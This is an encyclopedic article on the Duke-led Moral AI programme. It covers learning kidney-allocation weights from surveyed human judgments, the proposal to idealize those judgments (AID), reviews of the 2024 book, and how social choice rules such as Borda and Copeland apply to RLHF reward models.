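# Moral AI: Building Idealized Human Moral Judgments into AI Systems (Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer)

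## 2016 to 2020: the first framework and the kidney exchange study

Moral AI is a research programme that Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer began at Duke University in North Carolina in the mid-2010s. It concerns AI systems whose outputs settle moral questions, such as which of two patients receives a donated kidney. The three propose that such a system should predict what the people with a stake in the decision would judge if they were informed, clear-headed and impartial, and that whoever has to decide should use this prediction as advice. They developed the proposal in stages, working between 2016 and 2020 on how to collect people's moral judgments, model them statistically and use them in a working algorithm, and later on how to correct the judgments.

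The three come from different fields. Sinnott-Armstrong is a philosopher and professor of practical ethics who also runs experiments in moral psychology and brain science, according to Duke University's staff profile, *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong*. Schaich Borg is a neuroscientist and data scientist. Duke University lists brain imaging in people and electrical recordings in rats among her methods for studying social decisions. Conitzer is a computer scientist who has since left Duke and now directs a laboratory on cooperative AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Vincent Conitzer*.

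The team started from the complaint that AI systems of the time based their decisions on consequences alone. People also care about rights, family and professional roles, past promises, and motives. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, describes the project to build these factors into a machine, with a $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI safety. The team also hoped people could compare their own judgments with the system's output and notice where they had been partial or had overlooked something.

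### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

Researchers in machine ethics usually divide the ways of giving a machine moral judgment into top-down and bottom-up, terms that Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach set out in 2005. In a top-down approach, programmers choose an ethical theory and write it into the machine, which applies it to each case. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, object that ethicists support many theories and that it is hard to justify insisting on one. They add that the theories are too vague to program, conflict in real decisions and can lead to disaster when a machine takes them literally. For example, a computer told to minimize harm might calculate that killing all humans would do so in the long run.

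A bottom-up approach assumes no theory. The machine learns from examples of moral problems that people have judged, somewhat as a child does, and then predicts how people would judge new ones. But it may learn surface features that happen to match human judgments in the training examples and fail to match them elsewhere. And if nobody can interpret the model, its users won't know why it labels an act as wrong, so they can't justify a controversial decision or check whether the system is working. Freedman and colleagues also thought that the AI systems of 2020 lacked the common-sense understanding needed for moral judgment across many settings.

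Their own approach is a hybrid, which they recommend for restricted domains where it is fairly clear which features count. People first name the features of a case that they consider morally relevant, and the machine then learns from judged examples described only by those features. This assumes a little theory about which features matter, but that theory comes from the public rather than the programmer. People can also understand the model's predictions, because each one is based on a short list of features that they recognize as reasons.

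The hybrid label came late. Kumar reports that the team was presenting its work as bottom-up in 2016, and the first version of the kidney study, from 2018, does not include the discussion of the hybrid.

### The 2017 framework

Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) first set out the programme in general terms in a short conference paper, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether moral decision-making could have the kind of general theory that the rest of AI has. A better algorithm for maximizing expected utility is useful in any application, whereas ethics seemed to require new ad hoc rules for each one. The paper sketches two possible solutions, one using game theory and one using machine learning.

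Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties with different interests affect one another. The paper tests it on the trust game, a standard laboratory experiment. Player 1 receives $100 and may hand any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that part and gives it to player 2. Player 2 may then return any part to player 1. If player 1 hands over $50, player 2 gets $150; if player 2 then returns $75, player 1 finishes with $125 and player 2 with $75. If both players care only about their own money, player 2 has no reason to return anything. Player 1 can foresee this and so hands over nothing. In the actual experiment, however, people in both roles generally do give.

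Conitzer and colleagues argue that repairing the theory by making the players altruistic would miss the moral point. Such a repair adds some concern for the other player to each final payoff and then solves the game as usual. But player 2 owes player 1 something *because* player 1 took a risk that benefited player 2, and the final payoffs don't show who trusted whom. The obligation therefore has to enter while the game is being solved. Conitzer had already worked on a method of this kind with Joshua Letchford and Kamal Jain in 2008. It solves the game for selfish players, adjusts their preferences in light of the solution, and solves it again. After the adjustment, player 2 wants player 1 to end up with at least what player 1 could have had in the earlier solution, provided that player 2 does no worse than before. In the trust game, this means that player 2 cares about returning at least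 what player 1 gave. The method covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened so far.

The paper's other example shows a limit of game trees that no new solution method can remove. A runaway train will kill one person on the track unless player 1 diverts it to a second track, where it will kill one other person. The game tree has two mirror-image branches, each ending in one death. The branches may be labeled "do nothing" and "divert the train", but the labels are not formally part of the game. Yet many people, including philosophers, think it is wrong to divert the train because they consider doing harm worse than allowing it. A machine that receives only the tree cannot draw that distinction. The paper suggests marking one action at every decision point as "passive", and says other additions would probably follow, such as a record of what each person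 deserves for their conduct before the game. These additions are sensible enough, but each must come from someone who already knows which moral distinction the tree leaves out.

In the machine learning approach, researchers collect moral dilemmas, ask people which action would be right, describe each dilemma as a list of features, and train a classifier, a program that sorts new cases into categories. In 2017 the authors did not think language technology was good enough for a machine to work from a verbal description, so the choice of features mattered a lot. For kidney allocation, they mention the chance that the patient's body rejects the organ and how urgently the patient needs it. Even there, some features are open to dispute, such as whether a candidate once gave a large sum to medical research. For a system meant to work across domains, they look to psychology, especially Jonathan Haidt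 and Craig Joseph's list of moral foundations (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), and to philosophers' inventories of morally relevant features.

The team's early results from this approach used people's ratings of short scenarios on a five-point scale of wrongness. In one scenario, which Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues included in their slides for the paper, a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring through her talk. Kumar reports that by September 2016 the team's best algorithm predicted the rating correctly 55% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since always choosing the most common rating would probably beat 20% as well.

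One objection to learning from people is that the machine will never be morally better than they are. Conitzer and colleagues reply that if the model combines many people's views, the mistakes peculiar to each person should cancel out, so the pooled judgment may be better than any single contributor's. A trained classifier's output can even differ from some of the human answers it learned from, when those answers fit badly with the rest. They also reply that machine learning might uncover unnoticed general principles behind our judgments, which people could then use to improve their own intuitions.

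The washing-out argument holds for errors that differ from person to person, but not for errors that most people share. In an interview that Kumar quotes, Conitzer pointed out that the same surveys a century ago would have yielded much more racist and sexist answers, and that people a century from now may find our treatment of animals immoral. Framing is a related difficulty for the 2017 paper, because people judge the same dilemma differently when its wording or the order of the questions changes. A system should reproduce this effect if it is built to predict human judgments, but avoid it if it is built to make coherent ones. The paper does not choose between these aims, and the group's later work on idealized judgment is in large part an attempt to do so.

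### Kidney exchange

The kidney study applied the machine learning approach to a problem that computers were already solving. Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one, but the patient's body would reject it. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap, so that each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Longer cycles are possible, but exchanges usually cap them at two to four pairs, because surgeons must perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time so no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney.

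Freedman and colleagues list three reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. There may be no time to ask a human, as in a car about to crash. Each decision may be too small to bother anyone with, like placing a single advertisement, although together such decisions matter a great deal. Or the decision may involve a calculation that no human can do, as in kidney exchange, where finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is a very hard computational problem. To define "best" for the software, exchanges attach a weight to each possible transplant. Freedman and colleagues call the ways committees had been setting those weights opaque and ad hoc, and they asked whether the public's judgments could supply the weights instead.

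In the first survey, 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a short account of the kidney waiting list. Each named four patient features that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and dropped features that the US algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility. Age came first, with 80 answers for counting it and 10 against. Health that depends on behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 for and 5 against, and general health unrelated to the kidneys had 44 for and 9 against. Whether the patient has dependents came fourth, with 18 for and 5 against, and the team kept only the top three.

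Those counts measure what came to mind, not exactly what people believe. Only nine respondents mentioned a criminal record unprompted, but the researchers acknowledge that many more might have accepted it as relevant if asked directly. The instructions also gave age as an example of a possible feature, which probably raised its count.

**Comparing patients.** The team then reduced each feature to two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight possible patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. Each of 289 new participants judged all 28 pairs, choosing which of the two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The survey produced 8,092 of these pairwise comparisons.

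| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
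| 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Respondents favoured the light drinker who had had cancer over the healthy heavy drinker at either age. They apparently gave more weight to behaviour they saw as the patient's own doing than to bad luck, although the authors warn that other habits and illnesses might give a different result.

**From choices to scores.** The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every player i has a score pᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

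P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team fixed the top profile's score at 1. The second profile's score is 0.236, so the model predicts that a randomly chosen respondent comparing the two will choose the first with probability 1.000 / (1.000 + 0.236), or about 81%. Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce all the results exactly. In an example that Freedman and colleagues made up, 63 of 100 people prefer patient a to b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. The best scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59.

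An 81% chance of winning describes how often people choose a patient. The scores do not measure the value of saving each patient, so, as the authors point out, scores of 1.000 and 0.236 do not mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

**Breaking ties.** Survey participants never had to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another, so the team thought it would be wrong to let the scores affect how many people receive a kidney. Their algorithm first treats all patients alike and finds the largest number of transplants that the pool allows. Then, among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it chooses the one whose recipients have the highest total score.

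An example with three pairs shows how this works. In one pair the patient has blood type A and the donor type B. In each of the other two the patient has type B and the donor type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, because its donor gives only one kidney. Either swap means two transplants, so Q is 2 and the two type-B patients are tied. An ordinary algorithm would break the tie arbitrarily, based on some detail of the software. Suppose both patients are 30 and rarely drank, but one has had skin cancer. The new algorithm selects the swap that includes the patient who hasn't had cancer, because that swap has the higher total. But when the choice is between a cycle of three pairs and a cycle of two, the algorithm always chooses the cycle of three, whatever the patients' profiles.

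The same example shows how much the second step adds to what people said. About one in five comparisons between these two profiles would be expected to favour the patient who has had cancer, but that patient always loses a tie between the two.

### What the simulations found

Freedman and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated exchange, with a population modeled on that of the US-wide exchange where data allowed. Pairs arrived and left each day, and the software matched those it could. Half of the matches then fell through, as many do in reality for medical or logistical reasons. The team ran 20 five-year simulations with the ordinary algorithm and 20 with the new one.

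Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of the pairs that entered. The prioritizing algorithm could have matched fewer pairs overall, because although both algorithms find the maximum number of transplants on any given day, the choice of whom to match today changes who is left in the pool tomorrow. Prioritizing did change who got the kidneys. Patients with the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom profile, whereas every profile had roughly a 62% chance under the ordinary algorithm.

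Almost all of this difference occurred in one group of patient-donor pairs. A patient with blood type O can accept a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB can give only to a type AB patient. Pairs with such a patient or donor are the hardest to match, and their chances rose or fell sharply with the patient's profile. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms because there were usually enough partners for them. The new policy would therefore barely affect a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type, but it would greatly reduce that patient's chances of a match if they had type O blood.

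In a last experiment, the team replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 for the top profile to 0.993 for the bottom one. The results barely changed, and other sets of weights in the same order had only slightly more effect. It is reassuring that the doubtful step of treating Bradley-Terry scores as weights turns out not to matter much. It is more troubling that any difference in weight, however small, decides a tie between two patients. The model puts the 30-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer (0.036) ahead of the 70-year-old light drinker with past cancer (0.024) in only about 60% of comparisons, but the algorithm always favors the 30-year-old in a tie between them.

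### Limits of the study

The authors call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. They note that Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public and that a real policy would need more than two values for age. They also think that people making these judgments should be able to consult experts first. The respondents had to guess, for instance, at the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The authors want patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff all to take part, but say they do not know the right mix, since medical training is no special help in deciding how much it matters that a patient has small children. They take no position on whether the effect on hard-to-match patients counts for or against prioritizing patients this way.

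They claim that no fundamental technical obstacle prevents such a system, and the study supports this for collecting judgments, modelling them and putting them into an allocation algorithm. However, its inputs were the judgments people actually gave after reading a short description. The only protection against prejudice was the choice of features. The patient descriptions left out race, so the algorithm could not learn to use it directly, but the authors concede that subtler biases might still get through.

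The study also did little about disagreement, because it pooled the answers of all 289 respondents into one set of scores. Rachel Freedman, the study's first author, soon criticized this step. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the same survey answers to estimate how preferences vary across the population. Each time a pair entered the simulated pool, her algorithm drew a new set of weights from the estimated range, so minority views sometimes decided a tie. The algorithm still matched about 62% of patients, and the gap between the favoured and unfavoured profiles narrowed.

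## 2021 to 2024: artificial improved democracy and the book Moral AI

The kidney study used people's judgments without correcting them, even when they were guesses. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (*Journal of Practical Ethics*, December 2021), Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg of the University of Guelph in Canada proposed going further and predicting what the same people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. They call their method artificial improved democracy, or AID. It is democratic because it starts from surveys of the public, improved because it corrects for common errors, and artificial because a computer program carries it out.

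Their main example comes from a transplant surgeon they spoke to. Someone woke the surgeon at 3 a.m. to say that a kidney donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which patient would get the kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. Hospital ethics committees work in better conditions, but their members rarely have time to read everything either, and they may not share the values of the community that pays for the hospital.

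### Whose standard of error?

Moral judgments can go wrong when people lack or forget relevant facts, lose track of a complicated case, fix on one detail because they are angry or disgusted, or favour themselves, their friends or their own group. Nearly everyone accepts that these are faults, at least in an opponent. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that if a person already agrees that moral judgments shouldn't rest on ignorance, then correcting for ignorance applies that person's own standard rather than the programmer's. They compare this to the way linguists separate what speakers know of their language from how they perform on a particular occasion.

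The philosophical model is ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth developed in the early 1950s and which links the wrongness of an act to the reaction of an imagined observer. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu describe Firth's observer as disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and base their own design for an AI adviser on the theory. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's version, we are justified in believing an act wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. Deciding which acts are of the same kind requires a list of morally relevant features. It makes sense to condemn killing out of hatred but not killing in self-defence, whereas it would be arbitrary to condemn killing bald people but approve of killing people with hair. The Duke team gets its list from surveys.

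Some ideal observer theorists hold that an act is wrong because an ideal observer would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that this disapproval is evidence of wrongness, and they allow that ideal observers might sometimes be mistaken. They therefore don't have to say what wrongness consists in, but they need a reason to think that informed, impartial people are more often right. They argue briefly that an ideal observer should know what is wrong if anyone does.

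Asking what the public *would* think has a legal precedent. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court argued that Americans knew very little about the death penalty and would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that a 1976 study by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar confirmed this "Marshall hypothesis", but later tests have given it less support. Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014), in *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, surveyed students in a class on the death penalty and in another criminal justice class at the start and end of a semester. The students did know little at the start, but learning more did not reduce their support. Marshall had expected facts not to move people who favour the death penalty as retribution, but in this study supporters who cared little about retribution didn't change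 their minds either. Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, found "qualified support" for the hypothesis among 122 people in death penalty classes. Items about cost, deterrence and the race of the victim predicted a change of opinion, but surprisingly, items about innocence did not.

AID doesn't depend on Marshall having been right, because if information leaves a judgment unchanged, the corrected judgment is the same as the original. But the mixed record is a reason to be wary of guessing what informed people would think, even when the answer seems obvious, and AID has to predict this for people who never receive the information.

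### The seven steps

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose the same procedure for any area of moral decisions:

1. Ask members of the public or experts to describe the moral problems in that area.
2. Ask them which features are morally relevant.
3. Edit the list of features so that it is clear, complete and free of duplicates.
4. Construct cases in which the features conflict.
5. Ask people which act is wrong in each case.
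6. Extract a model of each individual's judgments.
7. Apply the model to new cases and improve it.

The earlier kidney study had used a simpler version of this, with three features and one pooled set of scores. By 2021 the team had surveyed people about many more features. The vast majority thought a patient's chances of getting a kidney should not depend on race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, politics, wealth or use of government benefits. Almost all thought that urgency, time on the waiting list, the chance of a successful transplant, age, health and life expectancy should count. Most also wanted to count smoking and the abuse of drugs or alcohol. Respondents disagreed about whether mental health, criminal records and dependents should count.

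The authors would add some features from ethicists' lists to cover those that respondents forget to mention. This step can introduce bias, so they would then ask new participants to check the result.

The fourth and fifth steps are needed because people are better at saying which features matter than how much each one matters. Researchers therefore infer the weights from choices between patients. On a website the team built for this, participants could also choose to flip a coin, which shows what differences they consider too small to matter. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly as features are added. Three features with two values each gave the earlier study 28 pairs of patients, and ten such features would give 523,776, so the team can ask about only a small, informative selection.

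The authors also do not believe that moral reasons simply add up. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. Life expectancy is a spread of probabilities, which most people handle badly. They hope that machine learning will capture some of these interactions, but do not expect it to capture them all.

### Correcting the model

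So far the model predicts actual judgments. Three corrections are meant to turn these into idealized ones.

To reduce bias, the designers leave out features that people reject, such as race. This isn't enough, because a postcode may carry much of the same information. The designers would also compare the chances of, for example, a black patient and a white patient who are otherwise alike, and adjust the model if the chances differ. This check requires data on race, so another part of the system has to hold information that the model must not use.

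To measure ignorance, researchers would either quiz respondents on what they know about transplants or give them no, some, moderate or much information and record how their judgments shift. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider the later judgment better, or at least closer to the person's real values, if the new information is relevant and the person sees that it is.

To measure confusion, researchers would vary whether the patients being compared differ in three, six or nine features. If a respondent puts great weight on drinking when there are nine features but little when there are three, the extra detail may have confused them, in which case the simpler comparison is a better guide to what they think. The authors admit that it may be hard to tell confusion from context-dependence. This is a bigger problem than they suggest, because by their own account a feature's importance often *should*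 depend on what else is true of the patient.

They treat framing similarly. When the wording or order of questions changes people's answers, the program should predict what someone who had seen both versions would judge. The 2017 framework had left open whether the system should reproduce framing effects, and this settles the question, at least in principle. Strong emotion is also on their list of errors, but they suggest no comparable experiment for it.

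Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these suggestions rough and say they had not tested all of them. They report survey results on which features people reject, the first step in correcting for bias, but no results from checking for proxies or from varying the information or the number of features. They also had no model that combined the corrections. They claim that nothing in principle prevents researchers from gathering the data.

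An invented example shows what a correction would do. Suppose that one respondent's choices fit this formula:

score = 0.10 × years of life gained + 0.30 × dependents − 0.25 × drinks per day

Patient A would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has four drinks a day, for a score of 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. Patient B would gain 10 years, has one dependent and doesn't drink, for a score of 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3. The model predicts that the respondent will choose B. But suppose the respondent penalized drinking because they believed it would shorten the patient's life, and then learns that the estimate of 20 years already accounts for this. If the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.10 per drink, A scores 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 and the predicted choice changes to A, as it would for any penalty below 0.175.

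For most users the program would have to estimate the new penalty from how other people responded to the information. If those responses varied so much that the corrected penalty could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20, A's score would be between 1.2 and 1.8, and the model couldn't predict which patient the informed respondent would choose. A respondent who thinks that heavy drinkers are simply less deserving of a kidney has made no factual mistake, so that person would keep the penalty at 0.25 and still choose B.

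### A second opinion at 3 a.m.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the surgeon, not the machine, to make the decision, at least for the foreseeable future. They imagine that the surgeon has already judged hundreds of conflicts between patients in calmer conditions, and that a program has learned from those judgments and corrected them. At 3 a.m. the surgeon leans towards patient A and consults the program. If it also selects A, the surgeon can be more confident. If it selects B, the surgeon has a reason to stop and think, and to call the ethics committee if there is time.

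This would be a good check on the surgeon's tiredness and haste, but a weaker one on settled prejudices, because the program learned from the same surgeon and can remove only the biases its designers know to look for. A mistaken correction does more harm in the kidney exchange algorithm, where the weights determine which patient is chosen and no one reviews each choice.

The authors compare AID to GPS. Drivers know that they are often ignorant or confused about the route, so they follow the device even when it goes against their instincts, and people might come to trust a moral adviser in the same way. The comparison is fair as far as motivation goes, but drivers have learned from experience when to trust GPS, because they notice when bad directions take them to the wrong place. A surgeon who gives the kidney to the wrong patient may never find out, so it is hard to see how users of a moral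 adviser could learn when to trust it.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also suggest uses for AID beyond allocating scarce organs. Cancer patients who join early trials of experimental drugs often greatly overestimate their chances of benefiting, which casts doubt on whether their consent is informed. AID would be used to ask whether these patients would still take part if they knew the real odds, as some probably would.

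### The book

The proposal reached general readers in 2024 with Penguin's *Moral AI: And How We Get There*, by Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer. They argue that people can build and use AI safely and ethically, but only if they think carefully about the values they want it to have. Szczęch (2025), in *Sztuczna Inteligencja*, a review in Polish, goes through the book's seven chapters. An introduction to AI is followed by chapters on safety, privacy, bias and responsibility. The chapter on bias covers software that advises American judges on whether to release defendants before trial. The chapter on responsibility discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the possible responsibility of the safety driver, the pedestrian, the designers, the company, the state government and the AI itself. The authors don't settle who was to blame, but warn that leaving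 the question open weakens the incentive to make such systems safer.

Chapter 6 presents AID, again with kidneys as the example. To correct for ignorance, the authors would survey people, assess what they know about transplants, fill the gaps and survey them again. They expect the resulting system to make mistakes, but fewer than a system with no morality built in or one that copies people's actual judgments. In the last chapter, they ask companies and governments to spread tools for building moral AI, share what works, train staff in ethics, involve the people who use the systems, and adopt public policies on moral AI.

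Reviewers disagreed about the book. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, strongly recommended it as accessible and thorough. Its reviewers found the chapters on privacy, bias and responsibility well done but familiar, and were slightly more worried than the authors about the risk of an AI apocalypse. Szczęch praised the clear language but called most of the discussion superficial and the first five chapters loosely connected digressions. Szczęch also complained that the book doesn't make clear whom it is for and often describes AI as if it were a conscious agent. Szczęch considered chapter 6 the most important and original part, and regretted that only about 15 pages deal with building morality into AI. That complaint is reasonable, since AID is the authors' own contribution and the part that most needs defending.

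### Objections

Szczęch also doubts the method because people's answers depend on the wording and order of the questions and on how researchers supply the missing information. A briefing on alcohol could emphasize addiction as an illness or the choices that lead to it. Both versions could be accurate, yet the first could lower the penalty for drinking and the second could raise it. Designers could therefore steer the "informed" judgment without saying anything false. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) worry in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that programmers who unintentionally build their values into a widely used algorithm could spread them much further than one person normally could.

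Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's defence is that respondents themselves say which features to leave out and whether new information is relevant. This works well for race, which nearly everyone wants to leave out. It helps less with criminal records, because people disagree about them and someone must still decide whether a penalty for past crimes is a bias to remove or a value to keep. The objection doesn't defeat the proposal, but the briefings need as much outside checking as the list of features.

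Another of Szczęch's criticisms seems too strong. Szczęch argues that calling idealized judgments better assumes a single true ethics, and that neither patient is a better or worse choice for the kidney. But a respondent who chose B because of a false belief about drinking has made a mistake by their own standards, even if there is no single true ethics.

Another worry is that users could suffer moral deskilling, which Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines as losing the ability to make moral decisions for lack of practice. Green credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Cave and colleagues explain how it could happen through what they call the automation paradox. An automatic system hides its users' incompetence and lets their skills decay, then tends to fail in unusual and difficult cases, when they need those skills most. They too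 mention GPS, but as a warning, because it hides people's poor sense of direction until it breaks down. In the worst case, people would use their moral faculties so little that they couldn't recognize a moral failure by the machine.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer in a single sentence that these dangers are overblown, can be minimized and matter less than the mistakes a moral AI would prevent. They give no evidence. Their proposed use of AID is a better defence, since a surgeon who judges first and consults the program afterwards still gets practice in making moral judgments. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, likewise argue that advice from a machine can improve people morally under the right conditions. But tired doctors with only minutes to decide would be tempted to ask the program first.

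The hardest problem is moral error that nearly everyone shares. AID removes mistakes that people would disown if someone pointed them out, but it keeps any view that most people hold calmly and with the facts in front of them. Conitzer had already conceded that surveys a century ago would have produced more racist answers. Better information might have changed some of those answers, but many respondents would not have listed race among the features to leave out. In the death penalty research, Lee and colleagues found that a semester of facts did not change students' views on retribution. Those views could be errors or sound values, depending on whether retribution is justified, and AID has no way to tell which. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can reply that they offer idealized judgments only as evidence, and that a method can improve on present practice without being perfect. Both points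 are true, but the evidence is weakest where a whole society makes the same mistake.

A more ambitious idealization might overcome such blind spots. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. The resulting wishes could be incomprehensible to the original people, whereas AID makes only corrections that respondents could recognize as applying their own standards.

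## 2024 to 2025: combining the judgments of people who disagree

People will still disagree after their judgments are corrected. Some well-informed people will think heavy drinkers less deserving of a kidney and others won't, but a kidney exchange needs one policy. In 2017 the Duke team suggested holding a vote among statistical models of different people, but left the details open. Conitzer's slides for a later talk, *Social Choice for Moral AI*, quote the team's questions from that year: "Whose preferences should count and what should be the voting rule used?"

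Conitzer returned to these questions in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, California. It argues that AI developers should use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules and other ways of combining people's views. The paper is mainly about chatbots rather than kidney allocation, and Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong are not among its twelve authors.

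Chatbot developers already combine people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people which of two answers to a question is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the standard reward model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as the kidney study.

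Fitting a reward model is in effect a voting rule, because the model gives each answer a single score and the fitting procedure has to strike some compromise when people disagree. The procedure treats their disagreement as random error around one correct score. That makes sense if a rater has misread an answer, but not if two raters have both understood it and hold different values. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the compromise deliberately.

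### From feedback to a collective decision

Ideally, everyone affected by a system would have a say. Since that is rarely possible, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative group, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them.

Feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. In 2024, written comments were natural and informative but not usable in training. Sorting answers alphabetically would be natural and usable, but would reveal nothing about anyone's values. The authors propose letting people choose between comparisons, rankings, ratings and comments, and having a language model translate all of it into numerical ratings.

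They then sketch several ways to add an explicit voting rule. In the simplest, a jury replaces the single rater. Each juror ranks several answers to the same question, the voting rule combines the rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking.

Another procedure starts with a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. Developers use it to simulate ratings from a sample of people that matches the affected population, then choose a formula to combine those ratings. This way, groups that are overrepresented among the paid raters get no extra influence.

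The simulated people could also vote directly on the answers. The chatbot would learn to imitate the winner, or a list of three winners that together represent the range of opinion. In the most radical version, the system holds a simulated election every time someone asks it a question, which applies the 2017 idea of voting models to chatbots. The authors tested none of these procedures, and all but the jury depend on predicting what people would say instead of asking them.

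They also express more doubt about correcting judgments than *Moral AI* does. They ask, but don't answer, whether the "true" values behind people's answers correspond to anything real, whether a correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could use corrections to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

### How a near-copy can change the winner

Suppose 100 people compare two answers, A and B. Sixty prefer A and 40 prefer B, so A wins. Then a third answer is added, B′, a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below B, perhaps because it contains a clumsy phrase. Everyone's preference between A and B stays the same.

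The Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century, gives an answer 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third. A gets 2 points from each of 60 people, for a total of 120. B gets 1 point from each of those 60 and 2 from each of the other 40, for a total of 140. B now wins, although A still beats each rival one-on-one by 60 to 40.

| | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
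| Borda points | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Bradley-Terry score (A = 1) | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.29 |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Bradley-Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of every comparison always rank answers in the same order as the Borda points. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models combine conflicting preferences in this way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this happens because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual average. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with B′, for an average of 70%, so it must score higher than A, which averages 60%. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although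 60% actually prefer A.

The kidney study was in effect a Borda election. Every respondent judged all 28 pairs of patients, so the Bradley-Terry scores ranked the eight profiles by the share of comparisons each won.

Other methods would keep A in first place. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers reduce each comparison to a majority verdict before they fit the scores. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many comparisons they win by majority, and A wins both of its comparisons. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore change which answer ranks first.

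The Copeland rule treats a majority of 51 to 49 the same as one of 99 to 1, so it isn't simply fairer than the Borda rule. Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. Choosing between these rules on a moral question means deciding whether a narrow majority's preference should prevail over an answer that more people can live with.

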